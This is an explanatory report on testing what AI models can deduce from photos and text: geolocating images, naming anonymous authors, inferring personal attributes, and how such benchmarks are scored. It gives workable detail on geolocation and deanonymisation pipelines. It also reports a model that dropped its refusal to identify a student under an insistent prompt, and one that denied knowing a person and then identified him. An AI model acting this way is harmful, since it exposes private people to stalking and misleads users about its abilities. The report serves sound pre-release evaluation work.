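# Measuring what AI models can deduce about places, people and hidden facts before release

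## What a model can deduce, and what counts as exceeding expectations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often work out facts that their input does not state by combining clues in the input with what they already know. This report calls this *inference ability*. For example, a model may name the beach in a holiday photo, the writer of an unsigned paragraph, or the part of a city where an anonymous forum user lives. Much of this ability seems to be a by-product of training on enormous amounts of text and pictures. This makes it hard for developers to decide what to test for before release, because they will not test for abilities they have not thought of.

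### The public tests of o3

The subject became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, a model that could reason at length about an image, crop and enlarge parts of it, and search the web while reasoning. Users of the social network X quickly found that it was good at *geolocation*, which means working out where a photo comes from, or where a person lives, from content rather than attached location data. According to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot excerpted, they gave it menus, shopfronts and selfies and told it to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View picture.

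Kelsey Piper, a journalist, gave o3 a photograph of her son on a beach that showed little else besides sand, waves and an overcast sky. o3 answered Marina State Beach, on Monterey Bay in California, where the family had gone on holiday. Piper (2025), in Vox's *AI can now stalk you with just a single vacation photo*, also mentioned that ChatGPT "doesn't always get it on the first try". The beach photograph is a single example, and a reader cannot tell how many others failed.

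Commenters suspected that o3 had used hidden metadata or had learned Piper's whereabouts from earlier chats. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, tried to rule out both explanations. He took one picture from Street View and the rest from his own unpublished photographs, re-saved screenshots of them to strip the metadata, and flipped them left to right. For a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 named the right region and then a point about 110 miles off. For a home-made flag among rocks in Nepal, it named the right stretch of trail to within about 8 km. It got the other three locations wrong, guessing Ohio for a Californian dorm room (though it correctly dated the photo to between 2000 and 2007), the Pacific Northwest for a close-up of a Michigan lawn, and the Ganges for a brown patch of the Mekong. When Alexander added that the river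 photo dated from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong from fourth place to first, but chose a stretch over a thousand miles from the right one. When shown a full view of the house behind the Michigan lawn, which contained far more clues, o3 still got the state wrong, guessing Minnesota.

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the game's top division, lost a five-round match to o3 by 22,054 points to 23,179, according to HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge*. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson wrote that o3 got all five countries right and twice landed within a few hundred metres. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 made the better guess in only two of the five rounds. Those two guesses were close enough to win the match.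 Patterson's score is a *human baseline*, a person's result on the same task, but Alexander doubted that it meant much. He tried the same pictures with no training and often came within 10 to 50 miles, because about half of them showed place-name signs.

That makes twelve pictures in all, two of them of the same Michigan property, which is enough to show that an ability exists but gives almost no idea of how often it works. A reader calling themselves Disordered Fermion then ran ten more photographs with Alexander's instructions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* lists the results. Four answers fell within about 3 km of the *ground truth*, the known correct answer. The other six missed by between 230 and 10,500 km, the worst being a scene in Illinois that o3 placed in Japan. The *median distance error* was about 255 km, meaning that half of the guesses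 were within that distance. The median describes these results better than the average of some 2,100 km, which mostly reflects the three largest misses. Fermion noticed that o3 did best on tourist spots, and Alexander came to agree. Piper's beach and Alexander's Nepalese trail are photographed much more often than a residential street in Michigan.

### Deduced, memorised or looked up

A model can deduce a right answer from clues. It can also have *memorised* the answer because the test item and its solution were in the training data, a flaw researchers call *contamination*. Or it can look the answer up by searching the web or reading information attached to the question, such as GPS tags in an image file. Only deduction counts as inference ability, but the answer looks the same in each case.

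It takes some effort to rule out that a model looked up the answer. Patterson planted false GPS coordinates in his files, and o3 ignored them, but in the Austrian round its web search seems to have found a site that named the town. *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes subtler leaks. Willison had to switch off ChatGPT's memory of past conversations before testing o3 on a view near his home in El Granada, California. o3's first guess was about 200 miles off and its second was right, but he later discovered that o3 had also had his rough location throughout the test. He repeated the test with photographs from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, and the answers were still convincing, which supports the general finding but not the El Granada result.

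Alexander's Nepal picture had never been online, so o3 cannot have memorised it. One reader objected that o3 had merely guessed that a person who plants a fantasy flag in high mountains is most likely near Everest. That may be true, but the guess would still be a deduction, based on travellers' habits instead of geology. A model that has seen thousands of other photographs of the same trail is not relying on memorisation either. Deduction depends on such general knowledge, which probably explains why models identify tourist spots more easily.

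### Locating, identifying and deducing attributes

Geolocation is one of three relevant families of ability, and it has improved considerably since o3. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the developer's best model located 6,000 photographs with a median error of 37 km, without search or metadata.

Models can also identify people. *Deanonymisation* means linking an unnamed text or account to a named person or to another account. In April 2026 Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author, as she describes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names, though it sometimes wrongly guessed other members of the same circle. *Frontier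 models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test in which models were given a single text and no tools. The strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 peer reviews. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have looked up or memorised the answers.

The remaining family is *attribute inference*, which means deducing a personal characteristic that someone did not state, such as age, job or income. It has had less publicity than the beach example, although *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) treats it as well known. In practice the three families overlap. Lermen and colleagues' system turns a user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts, then looks for a real person who fits it. When Anthropic asked models only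 to find the home area of anonymous Twitter users, the models regularly tried to identify the users first.

### What a model can do and what it will do

A *refusal*, where a model declines a task, shows that the model is unwilling to do the task but not whether it is able to. When Piper gave Claude an old college application essay, it was reluctant to identify a student, but it named her after she wrote a more insistent prompt.

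Refusals can also make a low score hard to interpret. Lermen and colleagues had an AI agent try to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those correct. Its *precision*, the share of named matches that are right, was 82%, and its *recall*, the share of all true matches that it finds, was 27%. The researchers counted the other 22 cases together as "refusals or abstentions", so the results don't show how much of the low recall was due to inability and how much to refusal.

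Asking the model whether it knows a person is not a reliable substitute for testing it either. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Claude answered that it did not know him and then reliably identified him from his writing. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rating of its familiarity with a person predicts its success quite well, so Stevens may be an exception, but a safety test should catch such exceptions.

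How well a model performs also depends on *elicitation*, which is the prompts, tools, thinking time and training that testers use to get its best performance. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low ability. For example, Piper found that her long prompt markedly improved o3's guesses, but Patterson did not use it.

Developers test models before release and publish a *system card* with each one, a report on its tests and safeguards. Readers need to know whether a result shows what the model can do or what it refuses to do. When the o3 photographs spread, OpenAI answered press questions mainly by pointing to refusals and safeguards. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that it had trained its models to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information". Piper objected that a stalker needs only the name of a beach, which is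 not private or sensitive information.

### Three meanings of "more than expected"

People say that an ability exceeded expectations when they mean one of three quite different things.

Someone may have stated a forecast that turned out too low. This case can be scored:

gap = measured score − score forecast beforehand

A positive gap means the model did better than the forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores of 2025 on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

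| Benchmark | Median forecast | Measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |

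Forecasters do not always guess low, and the gap between a forecast and the result means little without the spread of the forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* describes predictions made in 2021 for MATH, a set of competition problems. The actual score of 50.3% fell in the far tail of what forecasters had thought possible. A forecast can also give a date instead of a score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the biologists and forecasters thought that no model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

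The subtraction works only if the test stays the same between forecast and measurement, and often it does not. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that benchmark versions and test procedures had changed partway through the records that forecasters rely on. Measured scores can also be revised. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the gap between forecast and result. Forecasts in words are even harder to score. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes one of its author's January predictions, about AI and top mathematics journals, which she first judged a plain failure but found more ambiguous when she checked.

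None of these figures is a developer's own forecast, and none concerns finding or naming people. Where no forecast or test existed, there is no baseline for measuring how far a model exceeded expectations, so calling the gap "large" would be unfounded. An outsider can only document when the model came out, who first showed the ability, and whether the developer had published anything that mentioned it.

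People may also have known of the ability without knowing how accurate it was. o3's geolocation fits best here, though it looks unexpected to outsiders. Investigators at Bellingcat, a group known for *open-source investigation* (finding and verifying facts from publicly available material), had tested models on the same task in 2023, and OpenAI's statement listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among o3's uses. Daniel Kang, one of Alexander's readers, argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on such tasks, since they are easy to check. Alexander found that plausible, but noted that older models with less training of this kind did almost as well on one benchmark.

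"Emergent" has a different meaning from "exceeding expectations". Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent? (2025)* quotes and criticises, calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. This compares models with one another, not with what people expected. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that some sudden jumps shrink when researchers measure performance on a smoother scale. Even an ability that improves steadily can surprise people who have not measured it.

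### Labour as a protection

All this matters more because most of the facts in question were not secret. Anyone with enough patience could have found them, but the effort required protected people. Lermen and colleagues call this "practical obscurity", the assumption that unmasking someone is possible in theory but too much work to do widely. Courts have relied on the same idea. In a 2012 opinion that TeachPrivacy quotes, Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court wrote that people had expected the police would not, and "simply could not", secretly log every movement of a car for very long.

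Models reduce the time and money this work takes. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for work that could take an investigator hours. In one of Anthropic's tests, its model read and assessed a typical file in 11 minutes, while Anthropic estimated that an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read it. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, was not worried about his own profession when he saw what o3 could do, calling it "just the same job done quicker" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

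A model can remove the protection a person in a photograph gets from being hard to locate, even if it is slow and no better than a good investigator. In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Hasnain, 2025), Patterson reports that he mostly guessed in under two minutes, while o3 often took more than four. But very few players are as good as Patterson, and o3 was available with a $20-a-month subscription.

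## How a model gets from small clues to a hidden fact

To work out a hidden fact, a model has to identify clues, connect them with background knowledge, combine them, and choose one answer. It may not take these steps in order, and it may take some without writing them out. But models do better when researchers make them take the steps separately, and each step can go wrong in its own way.

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed GeoTrace, a procedure of this kind for photographs. The model first lists clues of up to 20 types, such as plants, road markings and shop signs, without guessing a location. It then narrows the location from country to street, using web search to check each hypothesis. The researchers tested GeoTrace on 525 outdoor photographs, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location away. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI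 model, GeoTrace placed 17% of the photographs within 1 km. When the researchers simply asked for the location, the model placed 8% within that distance, or 11% with web search. The share placed within 2,500 km hardly changed, because it was already 86% when they simply asked. Even a small model usually gets the continent right, so the extra steps mostly help it find the street.

### Noticing clues

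The clues that reveal a region are mostly different from those that reveal an exact spot. Shi and colleagues analyzed the reasoning that Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote for photographs it located correctly. When it came within 1 km, it mentioned signs in 69% of cases, small roadside fixtures in 66% and architecture in 56%. When it found only the rough area, it most often mentioned the type of environment (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%). The model may have relied on clues it didn't mention.

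A model can't use a clue it overlooks, however much it knows. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) suspect that models still struggle to pick out fine details in high-resolution images. Anthropic named both better vision and better knowledge of the world as reasons why its Mythos models locate photographs so much better than its Opus 5 model.

In text, the most useful clues are often barely hidden. In Anthropic's test with anonymous Twitter users, at least one of six models reliably placed 135 of 1,697 people within 1 km of their home. Of these, 95 had mentioned something like a student dormitory, a particular venue or a street name. Another 17 had left only indirect clues, such as dialect, slang, local television, transit lines or sports teams. Anthropic considered the other 23 mostly lucky guesses, in which a model named a city centre and the user happened to live nearby. So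 models found the exact neighbourhood of only about 1% of users from indirect clues alone, although they often got the general area right.

### Connecting clues with knowledge of the world

Models can draw different conclusions from the same clue. Anthropic gives the example of a photograph of a pub called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington. Opus 5 identified a mismatch, switched between possible answers, and chose Melbourne. All three had read the sign, but a name is a weak clue when several pubs share it, and only Mythos 5 made good enough use of the rest of the picture. Anthropic chose this example to illustrate a difference between its models, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

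A clue can also be correct but concern the wrong person. One of the Twitter users had written a memorial post for their grandmother that included her surname. Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, both searched for the surname in surname or genealogy records. They found the metropolitan area where the family came from, but the user lived 87 to 95 km from the places the models named.

Much of the relevant knowledge seems to come from training on text and pictures together. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the internal workings of two image models, CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. It reports that CLIP had learned to recognise visual patterns typical of particular countries, from landmarks to sporting events, and attributes this to the captions. *Textual Supervision Enhances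 Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on both text and images represent location much more clearly than models trained only on images. Captions contain many place names, which may be how geolocation can arise as a by-product of training.

Some clues need calculation as well as knowledge. Wagen (2025), in *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?*, noticed that o3 could usually estimate the latitude of his photographs to within a few degrees. In three examples it answered 40–45° N, 25–28° N and 34–36° S, and each range was right. Wagen's explanation is that o3 uses shadows. At noon on the equinox, an object of height H with a shadow of length S gives the height of the sun above the horizon, θ, and from that the latitude, φ:

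θ = arctan(H / S)

φ = 90° − θ

A shadow as long as the object therefore means a latitude of 45°. At other times of the year, one has to add the solar declination δ, which varies between −23.4° in the northern winter and +23.4° in the northern summer:

φ = 90° − θ + δ

The same shadow now means 22° N at the winter solstice, which is about the latitude of Cuba, or 68° N at the summer solstice, which is in northern Norway. So the season matters a great deal, and Wagen suggests that o3 infers it from trees and clothing. Away from noon, one also needs the hour angle h, which grows by 15° per hour:

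sin θ = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos h

The geometry is sound, but o3 probably doesn't get its answers this way. Wagen worked out the method in conversations with an AI model, and some of the details are wrong. For example, he writes that the noon formula overestimates latitude by 7–10° three hours after noon, but his own full equation gives an overestimate of 15° for a place at 45° latitude on the equinox. When he tried the method on a picture from Phnom Penh, he got 22° N, plus or minus 23° because he did not know the season. o3 gave 12–15° N, and the true latitude is 11.5° N. A shadow with no date can't narrow the latitude to three degrees, so o3 probably used other clues too, or identified the region first and worked out the latitude from that.

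### Combining weak clues

Most clues fit many places or people, but a few of them together may fit only one. Information theory uses *bits* to measure how much a clue narrows down the candidates. One bit halves their number, so a clue that fits one candidate in N is worth log₂ N bits. Picking one person out of about 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. If clues are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, their bits add up.

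In the best-known demonstration, recounted by Lermen and colleagues, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. By a rough calculation, sex provides 1 bit of information, eighty years of birth dates (about 29,000) provide 15, and 30,000 postcodes provide about 15 more, for a total of 31. Picking out one American from some 300 million takes only about 28. There are almost six possible combinations for every resident, so most people have a unique one. The remaining 13% presumably live mostly in postcodes with many people of their age. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study of mobile phone data by de Montjoye and colleagues, in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people.

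Naming someone who has been singled out also requires a record that contains the same facts and the person's name, or a reader who knows the person.

Bayes' rule shows how far a set of clues should raise one's confidence that a particular person is the right one. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the clues = odds before × likelihood ratio of clue 1 × likelihood ratio of clue 2 × …

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the clue if this person is the right one, divided by its probability if someone else is.

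Suppose an anonymous post comes from somebody in a city of about a million people (2²⁰, so singling out one person takes 20 bits). The writer mentions being a nurse, working nights and playing the harp. Dana, who lives there, fits all three. The numbers in this table are invented, and chosen to give whole numbers of bits.

| Clue | Share of all residents | Bits if independent | Share of those who fit the clues above | Bits really added |
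|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 in 128 | 7 | 1 in 128 | 7 |
| Works nights | 1 in 64 | 6 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Plays the harp | 1 in 4,096 | 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 12 |
| Total | | 25 | | 21 |

Before the clues, the odds that Dana wrote the post are about 1 to 2²⁰. If the clues were independent, they would multiply these odds by 2²⁵, giving 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. But nurses work nights much more often than other people, so once we know that the writer is a nurse, the night shifts add only 2 bits, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who treats the clues as independent will be almost certain that Dana wrote the post, although there is a one-in-three chance that someone else did. The result also depends on the starting odds, which are lower if the writer may not live in the city.

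In practice, models do treat related clues as if they were independent. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate k, the number of people in the world who fit everything a post discloses. Identifying the person then takes another log₂ k bits of information. One post came from a woman who was on the autism spectrum and had social anxiety. OpenAI's o3-mini multiplied by 10%, its figure for social anxiety in general, although the researchers put the rate among autistic people at 50%. It therefore counted the clue as 3.3 bits instead of 1. Ignored dependencies caused about 26% of the wrong estimates by o3-mini and GPT-4o that the researchers analysed.

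Models also made errors in the opposite direction, which can make people look much safer than they are. One post named a unique business, so k was 1, but the model assumed that one person in 10,000 used that name and estimated k at 250. In another case, o3-mini estimated that 2.5 million people fitted a description that fitted only one. Having o3-mini estimate each share among the people who fitted the relevant earlier clues, as in the fourth column of the table, raised the proportion of its estimates within a factor of five of the correct number from 59% to 73%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well be better at this.

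Bits can also measure location. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, compare the Earth's land area, about 148 million km², with the area in which the photograph could still have been taken after the model's answer. If the answer is within d kilometres of the truth, the information gained is:

bits = log₂ (148,000,000 / πd²)

By this formula, being right to within 2,500 km is worth about 3 bits, to within 25 km about 16 bits, and to within 1 km about 25 bits. Plants and climate can supply the first few bits, but going from the right city to the right street takes another 9, and vegetation rarely differs enough between two streets to provide them. The formula somewhat overstates the task because it treats all land as equally likely, while people take few photographs in the middle of deserts. Luo and colleagues multiply their scores by 100 but still label them as bits, so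 their score of 1,702 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro means about 17 bits.

### Settling on one answer

A model may have the right answer among its candidates and still choose another. This choice made a large difference in tests of Lermen and colleagues' system for linking accounts. The system builds a profile from a person's posts, searches for similar profiles, reasons about which of the best candidates is the match, and estimates how confident it should be. In a test with Reddit users, the true match was among the 15 most similar profiles about 80% of the time, but it often wasn't the most similar. In another test, which linked LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, recall at 99% precision was 4% with the similarity search alone and 45% with the reasoning step added.

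More candidates make the choice harder, but perhaps less than one would expect. When Lermen and colleagues increased the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, the system needed about six and a half more bits of information to find the right one. At 90% precision, its recall fell from 68% to 55%, while recall with the similarity search alone fell from 48% to 27%.

A model also has to decide when the evidence is too weak to support an answer. In *GeoContext* (2026), models that were allowed to leave the building in a photograph unnamed did so in 43.6% of their responses. When the researchers removed that option, the share fell to 1.6%. Forcing an answer makes sense in a test, because models tend to be confident about easy pictures, so counting only the answers they volunteer would overstate their ability. In real use, forcing an answer produces guesses that look like findings. *GeoContext* also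 describes models reaching wrong answers by relying too much on a location the user mentions and by confirming false claims about a location.

GeoTrace works down from country to street and commits to the most plausible country before it considers cities, so an early mistake can rule out the right street before the model gets to it. Shi and colleagues try to limit this by having the model check at the end whether everything fits together, and give a less precise answer if the evidence is thin.

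### Facts that no document states

The clues so far were in the input, but a model can also deduce a fact from clues scattered over its training data, even if no single document states it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Connecting the Dots*, using models that are now old. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". Then they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or compass direction between the coded city and a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not get the answer from a neighbouring town. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised.

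Afterwards the researchers asked the model which city the code stood for. The fine-tuning had not included this question, the prompt contained none of the distances, and the model did not reason step by step before answering. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use what it had learned. Asked to pick the typical food of City 50337 from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. Its estimates of distances to other faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. GPT-4's were off by about 180 km, and it also did better on the questions.

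The researchers also tried giving GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training it on them. This essentially failed, although they did not let the model reason in writing and did not try hard to make this version work. The comparison suggests that GPT-3.5 worked out the cities during training rather than when asked, but it doesn't show that models learn better from training than from a prompt.

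These results have several limits. The five cities are among the best known in the world, the training data contained almost nothing but relevant statements, and the code names signalled that there was something to identify. On harder tasks, such as recognising a mixture of two mathematical functions, the models did better than chance but poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of the time could make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. The main lesson for this report is that removing a fact from the training data may not remove it from the model. A developer who searches the data for a person's address and finds nothing can't conclude that the model is unable to work it out.

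Later work partly explains this result. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city task and several others with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model. They found that fine-tuning often has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activity. Their hypothesis is that the model already has a concept of, for example, Tokyo, and that training merely links the code name to it. That would explain why the model can immediately answer questions about food. The obvious candidate for such a vector is the difference between the model's activity for "Tokyo" and for the code name, but the vectors they found differed a lot from it, so the explanation is incomplete. The effect also depended on how many layers they trained. The model barely learned to identify the cities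 when they fine-tuned all of its layers, and it did better when they trained only one.

The same ability can lead models to false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested five language models and concluded that a single mechanism makes them both generalise correctly from new facts and invent wrong ones. Models associate concepts that occur together, which gives the right answer if one causes the other and a wrong answer if it doesn't. Other researchers have found models making inferences well beyond geography. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it were in the 19th century.

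### Whether a model's explanation shows how it reached its answer

Models usually give reasons when they locate a photograph or identify a person, but they can write these reasons after settling on an answer. The reasons are still tempting to believe because they resemble what a human expert would say. Talreja and colleagues noticed that models often jump straight to a location and then list details that justify it. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls some such cases "right-answer-wrong-logic".

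One of Shi and colleagues' examples may be of this kind. Their system determined the location of a photograph showing three shop signs in a shopping district in Austin, Texas. According to its written reasoning, it first identified the United States, then Texas, then Austin, and finally the district. It gave the combination of the three shops as evidence for Texas, but the shops aren't characteristic of the state, and their combination points only to that particular district. The model probably recognised the district first and filled in the state afterwards, although its instructions specified the reverse order.

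However, the written reasoning does help models locate photographs. When Luo and colleagues asked four models to analyse the clues before answering, the share of photographs placed within 564 metres rose by about 5 percentage points on average, even among those the models had been willing to locate without doing so. GPT-4.1's average error fell from 42 to 18 km, but its median error fell only from 7.3 to 6.5 km, so writing out the clues seems mainly to prevent large mistakes.

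Researchers can check a model's explanation without taking the model's word for it. *Where on Earth?* (2025) measures whether models that mention the clues people consider important also give better answers. However, a model could mention the right clues without using them. Counterfactual tests provide stronger evidence by changing part of the input and checking whether the answer changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) prepares for such a test by having a model write an explanation that mentions only relevant objects before it answers. If the explanation is accurate, altering one of those objects should affect the answer more than altering something the model didn't mention.

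Luo and colleagues tried a simple version with o3, which had correctly identified a church in Suzhou, China, using a steel cross as the main clue. When the researchers covered the cross, o3 could name only the city, based on the skyline and a broad stretch of water. This suggests the cross had mattered. The researchers saw the same effect several times but do not report how often it failed to appear.

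In larger experiments, Shi and colleagues removed revealing details from photographs, which reduced the share that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km from 17% to 11%. When they instead replaced such details with ones that suggested a different, plausible place, and sometimes added a faint watermark naming it, the share fell to 2.5%. They changed only about three features per picture. So models do depend on small details of the kind that appear in their output, and false clues mislead them if the clues fit together well.

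The difference between the two results also shows why it is hard to prove a model's explanation wrong. When Luo and colleagues hid one clue, o3 sometimes still found the right place by using others. If a model still gives the same answer without the clue it cited, it may never have used that clue, or it may have used it but had enough others to reach the answer anyway.

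## Measuring geolocation from photographs

To measure how well a model locates photographs, a tester collects photographs with known locations, asks the model for coordinates, and measures how far off they are. The tester doesn't have to trust what the model writes about its reasoning. This makes geolocation easier to score than most inference abilities. Even so, two research groups that tested the same model on street-level images in 2025 reported median errors of 3.5 km and 287 km. They chose their images differently and may have treated missing answers differently.

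### Building a test

The photographs usually come from Google Street View or from Flickr, a photo-sharing site where many users attach coordinates to their pictures. Some researchers take their own, so that no model can have seen them in training.

For *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) selected up to 200 cities from every continent and population class, then requested a Street View image from a random point within 10 km of each city, with the camera facing a random direction. This produced 1,602 images from 88 countries. Because the views were random, some presumably show little but road and bushes.

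Other researchers remove pictures they consider too hard or too easy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, assembled 6,152 street-level images from 123 countries and discarded those without signs or other clear clues. Shi and colleagues removed the easy pictures from their set of 525. They used CLIP, the image model that learned from captions, to score how closely each picture matched phrases such as "a photo of a landmark". They dropped every picture that scored above 0.75, then looked through the rest for famous places CLIP had missed.

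The tester then strips the metadata and decides which tools the model may use. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in an offline copy of Street View, without the address box and road labels that the website displays. The models could turn, zoom and move along the road, but they couldn't look anything up.

Finally, the tester asks for a latitude and longitude. Luo and colleagues asked for an address instead and converted it to coordinates with Google's mapping service. The error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the model's answer and the true location. Most researchers calculate it with the haversine formula, where φ₁ and λ₁ are the latitude and longitude of one point, φ₂ and λ₂ those of the other, and r is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km:

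d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

The formula treats the Earth as a perfect sphere. According to Mao and colleagues, this changes distances by less than 0.6%, which is too little to matter here.

### Summarising the errors

A test produces hundreds or thousands of error distances, and a few large ones can dominate the average, as they did in Disordered Fermion's test of o3. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Flash on 525 photographs with GeoTrace, their step-by-step procedure. The median error was 9.2 km, but the mean was 521 km, partly because the model missed 27 of the photographs by more than 2,500 km.

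The median avoids this problem, but it does not show how many guesses were close enough to find somebody. Researchers therefore also report the share of guesses within fixed distances. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) uses the common thresholds of 1 km for the right street, 25 km for the city, 200 km for the region, 750 km for the country and 2,500 km for the continent. These labels are approximate, since a circle with a radius of 1 km contains many streets. Luo and colleagues use a stricter limit of 564 metres (1,850 feet) because Californian privacy law treats a location as "precise" if it places a person within that radius.

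Many studies also report a GeoGuessr score, which runs from 0 to 5,000 points per picture. GeoGuessr doesn't publish its formula, so Haas and colleagues worked it out from recorded games. For the world map it is approximately:

score = 5000 · exp(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. Mao and colleagues calculate the constant from the size of the map and get 1,491.7, which is practically the same. The score halves with roughly every 1,035 km of error.

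| Error | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 | 2 |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 17 |
| 200 km | 4,373 | 627 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 | 3,691 |

The GeoGuessr score barely separates close guesses. An error of 5 km instead of 0.5 km lowers the score by 15 points, or 0.3% of the maximum, although it can be the difference between someone's neighbourhood and the other side of town. Suppose one model misses every photograph by 5 km, while another misses 99 out of 100 by 0.5 km and the last by 2,000 km. The first model averages 4,983 points and the second 4,961, even though the first never finds the right neighbourhood and the second almost always does. Penalising one large error so heavily is reasonable in a game where a single blunder can lose the match, but it makes the score a poor measure of the danger to a person in a photograph.

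### When a model doesn't answer

Models sometimes refuse to locate a photograph, say that they don't know, or reply without usable coordinates. Leaving these cases out favours models that answer only the easy questions.

Of the 13 models Luo and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o had by far the lowest median error, 0.4 km, but it answered only 13% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85% of the time, with a median error of 4.6 km. Across all the photographs, including those left unanswered, Gemini placed 20% within 564 metres and GPT-4o only 6%. When the researchers had GPT-4o analyse the clues first, it answered 74% of the cases it had previously left unanswered, but with a much higher median error of 15.5 km.

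Testers who count every missing answer as a failure may mistake unwillingness for inability. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on four sets of photographs. o3 named the right city most often, in 41% of cases on average. But it failed to give coordinates a third of the time, which helps explain why it placed only 37% of the photographs in one set within 1 km, while GPT-4.1 placed 61%.

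Newer models still have this problem. Mao and colleagues gave zero points for a missing answer and told the models how the scoring worked. Any guess scores more than zero, so abstaining always lowers a model's score, but GPT-5.2 abstained on 77% of the locations. On 80 locations that the researchers had chosen themselves, it averaged 1,243 points overall and 4,324 on those it answered. GPT-5.4 answered all 80 and averaged 4,221. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at recognising places, because GPT-5.2 may have skipped the hard ones.

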